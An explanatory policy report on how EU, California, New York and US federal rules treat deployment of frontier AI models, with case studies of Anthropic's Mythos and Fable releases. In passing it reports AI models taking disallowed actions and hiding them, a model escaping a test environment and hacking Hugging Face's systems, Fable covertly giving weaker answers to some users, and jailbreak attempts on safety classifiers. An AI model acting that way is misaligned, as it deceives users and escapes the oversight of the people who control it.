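A company that sells an agent built on its own unreleased model therefore answers to one regulator for both the agent and the model, so it can't tell a national authority that the problem lies in the model while telling the AI Office that it lies in the product. The AI Office can also find such an agent by looking at what is on sale, but to learn that a model used only by staff exists, it depends largely on the company's own notices and incident reports.

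## What counts as deployment in California, New York and a federal bill

California and New York require the largest AI developers to publish a safety report by the time they deploy a new model. Under the EU's rules, the fullest report goes to a regulator instead. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act shares most of its wording and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under both laws, a company that sells an agent built on an unreleased model has almost certainly deployed the model, so its report is due on the day the agent launches. It is less clear whether a report is due when a company calls early access a test, or launches a new version of a model it has already reported on, because both laws leave much of that decision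 to the company.

### What California requires, and when

According to *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, a developer deploys a frontier model when it lets a third party use, copy or change the model, or build it into other software. The definition doesn't depend on price, the number of users or whether the model is generally available. Its one exception is access given "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model".

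A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Every frontier developer must give basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them. A large frontier developer (one whose group had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year) must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card containing this information meets the requirement. The developer can redact trade secrets and anything whose disclosure would endanger security, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why.

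The report can be much narrower than a good system card. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also have contributed in one of a few ways, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. A company could therefore comply without publishing anything on prompt injection, which was probably the most useful part of the deep research card for subscribers.

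### Counting to 10^26

A frontier model is a general model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A model can therefore cross the line during post-training, after the company has already started selling a product built on it. Suppose the invented company with the paid agent trained its versions one after another, like this:

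| Version | Operations added | Total | Frontier model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 7 × 10^25 | 7 × 10^25 | No |
| Paid agent, day 90 | 2 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^25 | No |
| General version, day 160 | 3 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes |

On these numbers the company owes no report on day 90, even if it always intended to pass the threshold. That intention makes it a "frontier developer", so it must already not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk, but the duty to report depends on how much training the model has had. If the company had made the general version from a fresh copy of the pretrained model, the agent's training presumably wouldn't count. The total would then be exactly 10^26, not "greater than" 10^26, so the company would owe no report on day 160 either. This probably matters little for the most advanced models of 2026, whose pretraining alone is likely to exceed the threshold.

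Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one, could matter more. The law doesn't mention it, and a small model trained from scratch on a large model's answers is not obviously a "modification" of the large one. A company could put a distilled version of its unreleased model into a product and argue that the version its customers use was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, though that version might still be quite capable.

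The *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. The department must consider, among other things, whether people outside the company can verify that a model is covered. At the moment they mostly can't, because they would need to know how much computing the company used. The review does not cover the definition of "deploy".

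### A paid agent on an unreleased model

If the agent's model is above the threshold, the company makes it available to subscribers "for use" on day 90. The company might reply, as it could have under the White House commitments, that subscribers get the agent and not the model. This reply is weaker in California because SB 53 defines an AI model as an "engineered or machine-based system" that infers from its input how to generate outputs, and an agent fits that description about as well as a bare model does. The report must also include the model's "release date", so a company that insisted it hadn't released the model would have trouble completing the report.

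If the law had been in force in February 2025 and deep research's model had passed the threshold, OpenAI would have had to publish its report on 2 February instead of 25 February, regardless of the $200 price.

When the company opens the same model to every developer on day 160, the law requires a second report only if the company has substantially modified the model. Changing who can use the model, or how much they can use it, does not count as a modification. A company could therefore cite a low query cap in its first report as a reason to rate a catastrophic risk lower, much as OpenAI did for persuasion with deep research, and then remove the cap without having to publish a new report. The EU's code could require an updated report in that case.

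Under SB 53, again assuming a large enough model, OpenAI would have deployed GPT-4 by supplying it to Microsoft for Bing, a public product, and would have owed a report by then. Microsoft would not have owed one for GPT-4, because it hadn't trained the model. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) concludes that in New York, too, companies that only build on other developers' models are not frontier developers. Nobody would have had to report on the combination of GPT-4 with a search engine.

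### Invited testers and "experimental" releases

The exception for developing or evaluating a model clearly covers a laboratory that tests it for dangerous capabilities and specialists the company pays to attack it. This is sensible, because if such access counted as deployment, a company would have to publish its report before it could get the outside test results the report is supposed to summarise.

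A preview for 300 business customers is harder to classify. The company wants their feedback, the customers want to get their work done, and the law doesn't specify whose purpose counts. The company's purpose seems the more natural reading, since the company makes the model available. Its stated reason for opening the preview would then be important evidence. But the purpose has to be the "primary" one, and if the customers are paying, a court would probably conclude that the company's main purpose was to sell them something.

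A company can more easily claim the exception when access is free. The exception sets no limit on the number of testers, so Google might have invoked it for the "experimental" Gemini 2.5 Pro. But it would be hard to argue that every user of a free app is an evaluator, especially when the company is advertising the model as its best. The exception applies more clearly to code-named models on a comparison site such as LMArena, because visitors go there to judge answers. It applies less clearly to the unnamed models on OpenRouter, which programmers connected to their own projects.

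Access that falls within the exception isn't really internal use either, so it may not appear in the summaries that companies send to the state. The company must still follow its published safety framework and report serious incidents. But the public might not hear about the model as long as the company can call the access a test.

### New versions of a model already covered

Suppose a company has published a report on a model and then fine-tunes the model for lawyers. The computing used to train the original counts toward the new version's total, so the new version is also a frontier model. It needs its own report only if the company has "substantially modified" the original. SB 53 doesn't define that term, but it requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they determine when a model has changed enough to need a new report.

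A careful company might repeat a few tests on each version and publish again if the scores rise by a set amount. Another might write that it will use its judgement. The law doesn't clearly rule out the second approach, but a company that wrote down a definite test would have to follow it. The law doesn't define "new" either. A company that gives a version a new name and advertises it as a big advance would find it awkward to argue later that it was only a small update.

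An earlier report on a different model does not cover an unreleased model. If the company trains a new model from scratch and puts it into an agent under the old agent's name, a new report is due. Outsiders may have no way to tell that the model has changed.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. Goldman (2026) reported in *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities* that it did markedly better than rival systems on coding benchmarks. At launch it was available only in OpenAI's coding product, Codex, and not through the API, according to *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*. OpenAI released a system card at launch, which it had not done for deep research. The card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, covers both the model's safety training and the product's controls on internet access.

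The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had violated SB 53, which requires large developers to comply with their own published frameworks. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI had rated High for cybersecurity. At that level, OpenAI's framework called for safeguards against misalignment, such as a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said that OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before the launch.

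OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber capability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone over long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the system card. It also had no definitive test for long-range autonomy, it admitted, and relied on proxies and expert judgement. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have cleared up any confusion before the release.

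The critics have the stronger argument about timing. A company that finds an ambiguity in its own rules while preparing a launch can fix it first. SB 53 makes this easy, perhaps too easy, because a company that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. In the meantime, it could apparently launch a model under rules that nobody outside the company had seen.

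Whether OpenAI broke the law is less certain. SB 53's ban on misleading statements exempts those made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The duty to comply with the framework has no such exception, so an honest misreading might not be a defence. A court would still have to decide what the framework meant. Only the Attorney General can bring a case, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. The Attorney General's office told Fortune in February that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the possible violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is".

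### How New York differs

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and, on 27 March 2026, signed an amendment that largely replaced it, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The definitions in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) match California's on deployment, testing and the counting of computing operations, so the cases above should be decided the same way in New York. The deadline for the public report is also the same. The two laws differ mostly in what information the state can obtain and how it can act on it.

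| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | None | Large developers file a statement and renew it at least every two years |
| Serious incidents | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of determining, or having good reason to believe, that one occurred |
| Timing of internal-use summaries | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the company chooses | Every three months, or another schedule that the state agrees to |
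| Highest penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Both states shorten the deadline for reporting an incident to 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

New York requires large developers to register before they have to report on a model. The New York State Senate's *Section 1428 Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) bars them from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. Failing to file carries a penalty of $1,000 a day, which is trivial for companies of this size. The statement identifies the company, its owners and its contacts but doesn't have to list models, so the state will know which companies to ask about unreleased models but not which models to ask about.

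The power to make rules may matter more. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lets the new office that runs the scheme consider further reporting and publication requirements. The office could perhaps require companies to name each model their products run on. The act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, but a model used in a national product would meet that condition.

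Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. California's 2025 wording may therefore determine what counts as deployment in much of the country.

### Use by the company's own staff

Staff are not third parties, so internal use doesn't require a public report in either state. But both laws require a large developer's framework to describe how the developer manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The framework must also describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally".

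Neither law defines "extensively". It could refer to the number of staff, the hours of use, or how far the company relies on the results. Ten engineers who let a model rewrite the company's training software might create more risk than 5,000 employees who use it to draft emails, but "extensively" suggests the employees' use more than the engineers'. In practice, each company will decide for itself what counts as extensive use. Anthropic's review before widespread staff use of Claude Mythos Preview is one example of how a company might do this.

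Large developers must also send the state a confidential summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. A developer can't easily avoid this duty by doing no assessments, because it must have a framework for assessing these risks and comply with it. Kwon and Casper point out that the states get the summaries without the test data behind them and can't independently check them. Both laws exempt the summaries from public records requests.

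The summaries can also arrive late. If the invented company sends one just before its staff start using the model on day 60, the next is due around day 150. By then subscribers have had the agent for about two months, and the state has already learned of the model from the public report on day 90. If a model never leaves the company, though, the summary may be the only information the state receives about it.

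California protects employees who work on serious safety risks if they report a violation or a catastrophic danger. Kwon and Casper note that New York's act has no equivalent protection. Both laws require companies to report incidents involving internal use, but the threshold is very high. A "critical safety incident" generally involves death, injury or catastrophic harm. A model that deceives its developer to escape controls can count without such harm, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

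In July 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that one of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). This seems to be a correct reading of the law, but it is a poor result for a law meant to give the state early evidence of danger. New York's 72-hour reporting deadline wouldn't help, because New York defines an incident the same way.

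OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it. The company wants the law to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Under its proposal, companies would have to monitor their most capable models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and protect them better throughout development (Сизов, 2026, *OpenAI закликає Каліфорнію посилити законопроект про безпеку штучного інтелекту*). Both requirements concern the period before any outsider has access. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a study of how to put SB 53 into practice, also says that California will need to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

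### The federal bill and "custody"

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) on the day SB 53 became law. The bill would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and model weights. They could not deploy a system unless they complied.

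The bill defines "deploy" as to release, sell or otherwise provide access to a system "outside the custody of the developer". This is a little unclear for a hosted agent, whose weights stay on the company's own servers. "Outside the custody" probably describes where the users are, in which case a paid agent built on an unreleased model counts as deployed from its first day. A company could argue that the system never leaves its custody, however many people use it, but then the bill's ban on deployment would apply to downloadable models and miss nearly every commercial chatbot, which can't be what the senators intended. The bill also defines an AI system as a "model, program, or tool", so selling only the product would still count as deployment.

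Unlike the state laws, the bill has no exception for testing, so giving a model to an outside laboratory for a week of safety tests would apparently count as deployment. The harm would be limited, because the developer would only need to be taking part in the programme already, and the bill doesn't require a system to pass any test before deployment. A specialised version of an existing model also wouldn't raise the state laws' question of whether it is a substantial modification, because the duty to take part belongs to the developer and doesn't restart with each version.

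The duty would also begin as soon as a developer takes steps to start a training run, if the system is for use in interstate or foreign commerce. The penalty of at least $1 million a day applies to breaking the duty to take part as well as to unlawful deployment, so Kwon and Casper seem mistaken when they write that the bill has no enforcement mechanism for systems that stay inside the company. They are more convincing when they say that the department would struggle to learn which companies to ask about internal systems, because the bill has no registration duty.

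The federal bill would do little for customers directly, because the department would give its test results to the developer and its recommendations to Congress, and the developer wouldn't have to publish anything. A subscriber to a research agent would learn more under SB 53, but the federal bill would be much more useful to a government that wanted to examine the model itself.

LegisLetter's *S. 2938* shows no progress since the bill went to committee on the day it was introduced. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Another draft bill, by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, follows the states' approach more closely. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center, it would turn the states' shared approach into a single federal framework and override other state law.

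## Claude Mythos Preview and access for selected partners, April to June 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic gave a limited group of partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model, and announced that it would not make the model generally available. It published a full system card the same day, even though hardly anyone could use the model, whereas OpenAI and Google had each released a model to the public before publishing its card. European officials could read the Mythos Preview card but mostly couldn't test the model, and it was unclear whether EU law gave them any right to test it.

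### Why Anthropic withheld the model

Early signs in training suggested that Claude Mythos Preview would be unusually capable, so Anthropic held its 24-hour review before opening an early version to staff on 24 February. The review was chiefly to check that the model wouldn't damage the company's own infrastructure. In testing, the model found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the program's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic reported in June that, in a test on Firefox's JavaScript engine without some of the browser's defences, Mythos Preview wrote a fully working attack in 70.8% of attempts. Claude Opus 4.8, then its best model on general sale, did so in 8.8%.

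These abilities would also help attackers if everyone had them, so Anthropic gave them to defenders first. Its programme, Project Glasswing, began with 12 American technology companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Amazon, and 40 other organisations that Anthropic didn't name, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. The terms allowed partners to use the model only for cybersecurity.

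Anthropic wrote in a footnote to the card that the restriction did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The policy concerns the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence, and Anthropic had concluded that these risks remained low. It could apparently have sold the model to everyone without breaking the policy, even though it thought this would be dangerous.

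Publishing the card seems to have been largely a choice as well. The policy requires an analysis when Anthropic "releases" a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already reported on. In the card, Anthropic wrote both that it had decided "to release the model to a small number of partners" and that "the model has not been released". If giving access to partners does not count as a release, the policy did not require an analysis. Anthropic said it was important to document the model and learn from it while developing the next ones for general sale.

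California's SB 53 has an exception for developing or evaluating a model, but it fits poorly here because Glasswing's partners were using Mythos Preview to secure software. If the model was above the law's computing threshold, Anthropic probably had to publish some report by 7 April. A short summary of catastrophic risks would have been enough, but Anthropic published about 245 pages. It disclosed that its models had, on rare occasions, taken clearly disallowed actions and, even more rarely, seemed to hide them. It also admitted that late in its testing it had found oversights that put it at risk of underestimating what its models could do.

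Anthropic never made Mythos Preview generally available and offered partners a successor on 9 June, so a duty tied to general availability would never have applied to Mythos Preview.

### Which conclusions depend on restricted access

Some of the card's conclusions would hold however many people had the model, and others would not.

| Risk | Anthropic's conclusion in April | Does it depend on restricted access? |
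|---|---|---|
| New kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Low, with substantial uncertainty | No, Anthropic expected the same after a general release |
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Probably not much, since it relies mainly on filters |
| Harmful actions by the model itself | Very low, but higher than for earlier models | Partly |
| Automating AI research | The model does not cross the policy's threshold | No, it concerns the model's abilities and staff use |
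| Cyberattacks | Too dangerous for general sale | Yes |

The April assessment of harmful actions by the model itself left out two ways it could cause disaster, by sabotaging research at other AI developers or by distorting decisions inside major governments. Anthropic assessed both in June, when it put a version of the successor on general sale, and kept its risk rating at very low. The first omission is questionable because Amazon and Microsoft, both Glasswing partners, had signed the EU's code for makers of large general models. The assumption that Mythos Preview would not be used in their AI research therefore rested more on the contract terms than on the list of partners.

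Restricting access also leaves a company with less evidence of how people misuse a model or get around its filters. Anthropic pays outsiders to find ways around its filters and watches for real misuse. It wrote that for Mythos Preview, both kinds of work would rely on its generally available models because so few people had access to Mythos Preview itself. A few dozen security teams with permission to look for software flaws will probably miss problems that thousands of hostile users would find.

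Anthropic wrote that its conclusion on new weapons would hold "even if we were to release the model for general availability". A rule could require companies to state, for every risk, whether their conclusion would hold under general release, so that readers would know which parts of an early report to stop relying on when a company later widens access. The EU's code comes close, since it requires a model report to include what would make the company's reasoning fail.

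### The European dispute

Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview and published its findings within about a week of the launch. One test simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps and averaged 22 across its attempts, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, according to the law firm CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*. The institute couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

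EU bodies had much less information. According to The Decoder, POLITICO spoke to officials at eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe, and only Germany's confirmed that it was in talks with Anthropic. It had not been able to test the model. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, declined to say whether it was in contact with the company. The Commission's AI Office talked regularly with Anthropic but didn't answer when asked whether it had access to Mythos.

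Commission officials met Anthropic on 15 April. Two days later, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said Anthropic had committed to the EU's Code of Practice. He said the code required the company to assess and reduce risks from "a service that may or may not be offered in Europe", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Briefs EU Regulators on Mythos Cybersecurity Concerns*.

Regnier was probably right that some duties applied, such as the code's lighter tests during development. But the model report was not yet due because the model had not been placed on the market. In April the Commission could ask questions but could not compel answers, and it could not demand a copy of the model for testing until August.

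Laura Caroli, a researcher who helped draft the AI Act, told POLITICO that the EU had been sidelined because Anthropic had not released Mythos Preview on the market, and that binding duties would apply if it did. The Decoder objected that the Commission's guidelines count some internal use as market placement. Anthropic's staff had been using the model since February, quite possibly to write and secure the products that Europeans buy. The objection is reasonable, but it relies on facts about internal use that only Anthropic has.

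CMS doubted that the EU had any jurisdiction at that stage. The firm thought it unclear whether the Act's clause on output used in the Union would apply to a model that nobody in the EU can use but that someone elsewhere uses to hack European computers. The same question arises if an American partner uses the model to repair an operating system and computers in Europe run the repair. Even if running the repair counts as using the output, the clause covers AI systems, while the duties in dispute apply to models.

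CMS also thought that Anthropic could probably rely on the exemption for research and testing before market placement, but this argument seems less convincing. The exemption leaves out testing in real-world conditions. CMS thought Glasswing probably didn't count as such testing, but the partners were protecting software that people used. Mythos Preview also had a price, which Anthropic said was more than double its successor's. Anthropic's better defence was that a company that supplies a model only in America has not supplied it on the EU market. Agence France-Presse reported that all 40 organisations were from the United States. That defence would weaken if the partners' engineers in Dublin or Munich were using the model, or once European organisations joined.

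They may well have joined before long, since Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 new organisations in more than fifteen countries. On 1 June Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA would be among them. *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), a commentary from the Brussels think tank CEPS, said ENISA had spent weeks petitioning for a place and objected that the EU had to ask a private American company for permission to examine a threat to its own infrastructure. ENISA joined as a defender, not a regulator. Its access would help it protect networks but gave the AI Office no model report and no say over how Anthropic used or shared the model.

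CEPS and The Decoder blame Europe's lack of technical capacity more than its laws. The British institute has more than 100 technical staff and had tested at least 16 models, which made it a useful partner for AI companies. The AI Office employed more than 125 people but had struggled to hire specialists because of rigid pay and slow procedures. Capacity surely explains why Anthropic went to London first, but not why Brussels couldn't insist. Caroli has a better explanation for that, which is that the strongest duties had not begun.

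The EU obligations began on 9 June at the latest, when Anthropic launched a public version of the successor model "everywhere". The Commission treats all versions from one pretraining run as a single model, so the AI Office was then entitled to a report that also covered the successor's restricted version. Anthropic called the successor a new model, and the report had to cover Mythos Preview as well only if both came from the same run.

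### One model under two names

Anthropic launched the successor as a pair. Claude Mythos 5 went to Glasswing partners, and Claude Fable 5 went on general sale. This was 63 days after Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too risky for the public, a reversal that Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) emphasised. (Three days later the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw both, until 1 July.)

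Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, but Mythos 5 runs with some of Fable 5's classifiers turned off. These classifiers are separate AI systems that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and a few other subjects. When a classifier flags a request in Anthropic's apps, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead and the app notifies the user. Software developers who connect to Fable 5 directly get a refusal unless they have set up a fallback.

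One system card covers both, and Anthropic wrote that it had noted throughout which one it tested. A single account is enough for anything that depends on the weights, such as how the model was trained or whether it deceives people. The two differ most in cybersecurity, where Anthropic reported scores only for Mythos 5 with safeguards off.

| Test | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
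| Writing a working attack on Firefox's engine | 88.4% | 70.8% | 8.8% |
| Reproducing a known flaw from a description | 83.8% | 83.1% | 78.1% |
| Finding a flaw that lets an attacker write to memory | 32.4% | 31.1% | 18.2% |

Readers have to use the last column for Fable 5's figure. Anthropic reasoned that its classifiers flag cybersecurity work so reliably that Fable's users get Opus 4.8's performance. In a further test, on the JavaScript engine inside Chrome, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after 27 turns on average, which raises the question of how much the stronger model had achieved by then. Anthropic found that in a version of Fable that refuses outright, the classifiers prevented any progress on its cyber tests, though nobody in those tests was trying to evade them.

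Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards across most or all such tasks, and found none. But the British institute made some progress towards one, and within a few hours it got Fable 5 to answer single questions about offensive hacking.

Fable's cyber rating therefore depends on the safeguards, much as OpenAI's persuasion rating for deep research depended on a query limit. The joint card is better on this point than the deep research card was, because it covers more than the public product. Its Mythos 5 column shows roughly what someone would get by breaking the classifiers, so a Fable customer can treat it as the worst case.

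On most other work, Fable and Mythos 5 perform alike. Early data in Anthropic's launch post showed that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback, but that average includes many people who never ask about biology. Fable passed most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, so a biochemist who paid for Fable would mostly have been using the older model. The public also cannot match some of Mythos 5's coding scores with Fable. Mythos 5 scored 84% to 93% on ProgramBench, a programming test, but Mowshowitz noted in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Fable's classifiers block the tasks.

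The names Fable 5 and Mythos 5 do not precisely identify which safeguards are on. Anthropic planned to give selected biologists the model with the biology and chemistry classifiers off and the cyber classifiers on. Its launch post called this version Fable 5 with some safeguards removed in one passage and Mythos 5 in another. A regulator would learn more from a list of the safeguards that apply to each group of customers. Such a list matters because a company can turn off a classifier without retraining the model. California requires a new report for a "substantially modified" model, and a company could argue that a model with identical weights has not been modified.

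Anthropic also changed Fable's safeguards within days of the launch. At first, when someone asked for help building advanced AI, Fable gave deliberately weaker answers without telling the user. *Behold Mythos!*, a newsletter article, quotes the original card, which listed light retraining among the possible methods. If Anthropic used that method, those users were getting slightly different weights from Mythos 5. The card had disclosed the limit, so critics could object quickly. Developers were furious, and Anthropic switched to an open refusal or fallback and corrected the card by 11 June.

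### Versions 5.1 and 5.2

Anthropic kept the pairing for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and for version 5.2 on 9 November. It also began to show more clearly how much the safeguards reduced performance. The blogger paddo (2026) noted in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that the 5.1 launch was the first to list both models in one benchmark table. Fable scored 5.1 percentage points below Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because the cyber safeguards had interrupted tasks unrelated to hacking.

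According to paddo, the 5.1 card also showed that in Anthropic's attack tests, every successful attack had worked against the fallback model. Safeguards that stop a customer from misusing the strong model can therefore route the customer's work to a model that is easier to attack. Tests of Mythos alone would have missed this. Customers need test results for the product they use, including the fallback, as well as for the model at its strongest.

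The score table on Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page gives results for Fable unless marked otherwise. Fable and Mythos score similarly on a test of scientific research, at 74.6% and 75.3%. For cybersecurity and protein design, the table gives scores for Mythos but not Fable, alongside results for the cheaper Opus 5.5 "without safeguards". The labels are accurate, but someone choosing between products for everyday use can't tell from those rows how the products would perform for them.

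In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepted most of the risk judgements in Anthropic's 5.2 card but objected to its decision that the model, under either name, had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research. He cited an estimate by METR, a nonprofit tester, that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. In June Anthropic had treated a sustained doubling as the sign to look for. If he is right, the danger comes from how Anthropic's own staff use the model, and restricting customers' access to Mythos does little to reduce it.

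Anthropic also uses the restricted version in Claude Security, a product with many more customers. It scans a company's code for flaws and suggests repairs for a person to review. When Mythos 5.1 came out, Anthropic limited direct access to vetted people and organisations but used the model to run Claude Security for every Enterprise customer. The product now runs on Mythos 5.2. Under a rule that takes effect at general availability, Anthropic could say that Mythos is still a limited release, even though any Enterprise customer can use it through the scanner.

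The extra risk is probably small, because the scanner does one job and Fable 5.1 already lets anyone look for flaws in source code. Claude Security's customers could also learn from the card which model they were using, unlike Bing's users in February 2023. But the card has no section on the scanner itself, so it doesn't show how often the suggested repairs are wrong or whether hostile text hidden in the code can mislead the scanner.

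## Government access before release, and outside use of unreleased models, June to December 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It invites AI developers to let the US government examine their strongest models for up to 30 days before selected partners get them. Participation is formally voluntary, but within four weeks the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and asked OpenAI to limit the launch of a new model family. That autumn, a startup proved a famous conjecture with a model unavailable to the public, and vetted laboratories could pay for a biology model that was not on general sale.

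### When the 30 days begin

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave officials 60 days to design a framework through which developers could offer this access before they "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". A partner programme like Anthropic's Project Glasswing therefore counts as a release, and the 30 days are measured back from its start. The word "other" suggests that the drafters saw the government as the first trusted partner.

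Some summaries miss this. The law firm King & Spalding, for example, put the 30 days before "public release". For Claude Mythos Preview, the government's 30 days would have begun on 8 March under the order's wording, 12 days after Anthropic's staff got the model and 30 days before the Glasswing partners did. If the 30 days were counted back from public release, they would not have begun, because Anthropic never released the model to the public.

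The order doesn't define "release", and it has no rule for two cases. In the first, a company might skip the partner stage and sell a research agent directly to the public. Its subscribers aren't trusted partners in any ordinary sense, though it would be odd if the government got less warning of a public launch than of a private one. In the second, the company might give its partners only a product and argue that it hasn't released the model inside.

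The 30 days are also a maximum, so a developer could offer two days and still comply with the wording. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a draft from May would have allowed up to 90 days. For the invented company that finishes pretraining on day 0 and launches its agent on day 90, a 90-day window would have opened before any post-training, so the government would have received a model quite unlike the one customers would use.

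### Which models the order covers

The order has officials measure what a model can do, rather than count computing operations as California does. Officials must develop a classified test of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can ask for a decision while a model is still in development.

This avoids the problem with small models that learn from large ones, since a distilled model that hacks well would be covered however little computing went into it. But it would apparently not cover a model that is dangerous in other ways, such as one that is brilliant at designing viruses but mediocre at breaking into computers. Because the test is classified, outsiders can't check whether a given model should be on the list.

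The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned of gaps if major developers declined to take part, officials drew the criteria too narrowly, or the review was too short to find the risks. It also noted that Anthropic and OpenAI already had agreements giving NIST, the government's standards agency, access to major new models before and after "their public release". The order's main advance on those agreements is to time access by when partners get a model, which is earlier than public release.

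Of the four duties (testing, publication, government access and notification), the order deals mainly with government access. It requires no public report, and the access comes with nondisclosure rules. It also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models "where appropriate". A small hospital could then rely on a model before the public can use it, and the order gives the hospital no right to see the test results.

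### Nineteen days without Fable and Mythos

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for selected partners a week after the order. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to both. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, described the measure as a federal ban on foreigners using Fable. Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone, presumably because it could not quickly tell which users were foreign, and restored them on 1 July.

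The government acted after the launch but before the voluntary framework existed, so the 30-day window did not apply. Whether Anthropic had "released" Mythos 5 by giving it to partners also made no difference, because a ban on certain users can cover a partner programme as well as a public app.

Just Security, a law and policy journal, had pointed out that the administration could not lawfully create a permit system through the order without a statute to support it. Export controls were a legal authority the administration already had.

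The controls on Anthropic's models ended on terms set out in a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. He reserved the right to reimpose them "should circumstances change" or should Anthropic break its commitments. According to the law firm Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules*, the letter contained no criteria for reimposing the controls and no standard for other companies. The firm also noted that Anthropic's business customers got no notice when the controls began or ended.

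### GPT-5.6 and the argument about licensing

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. At the government's request, it first gave access to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. OpenAI said it didn't think this arrangement should become the long-term default, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

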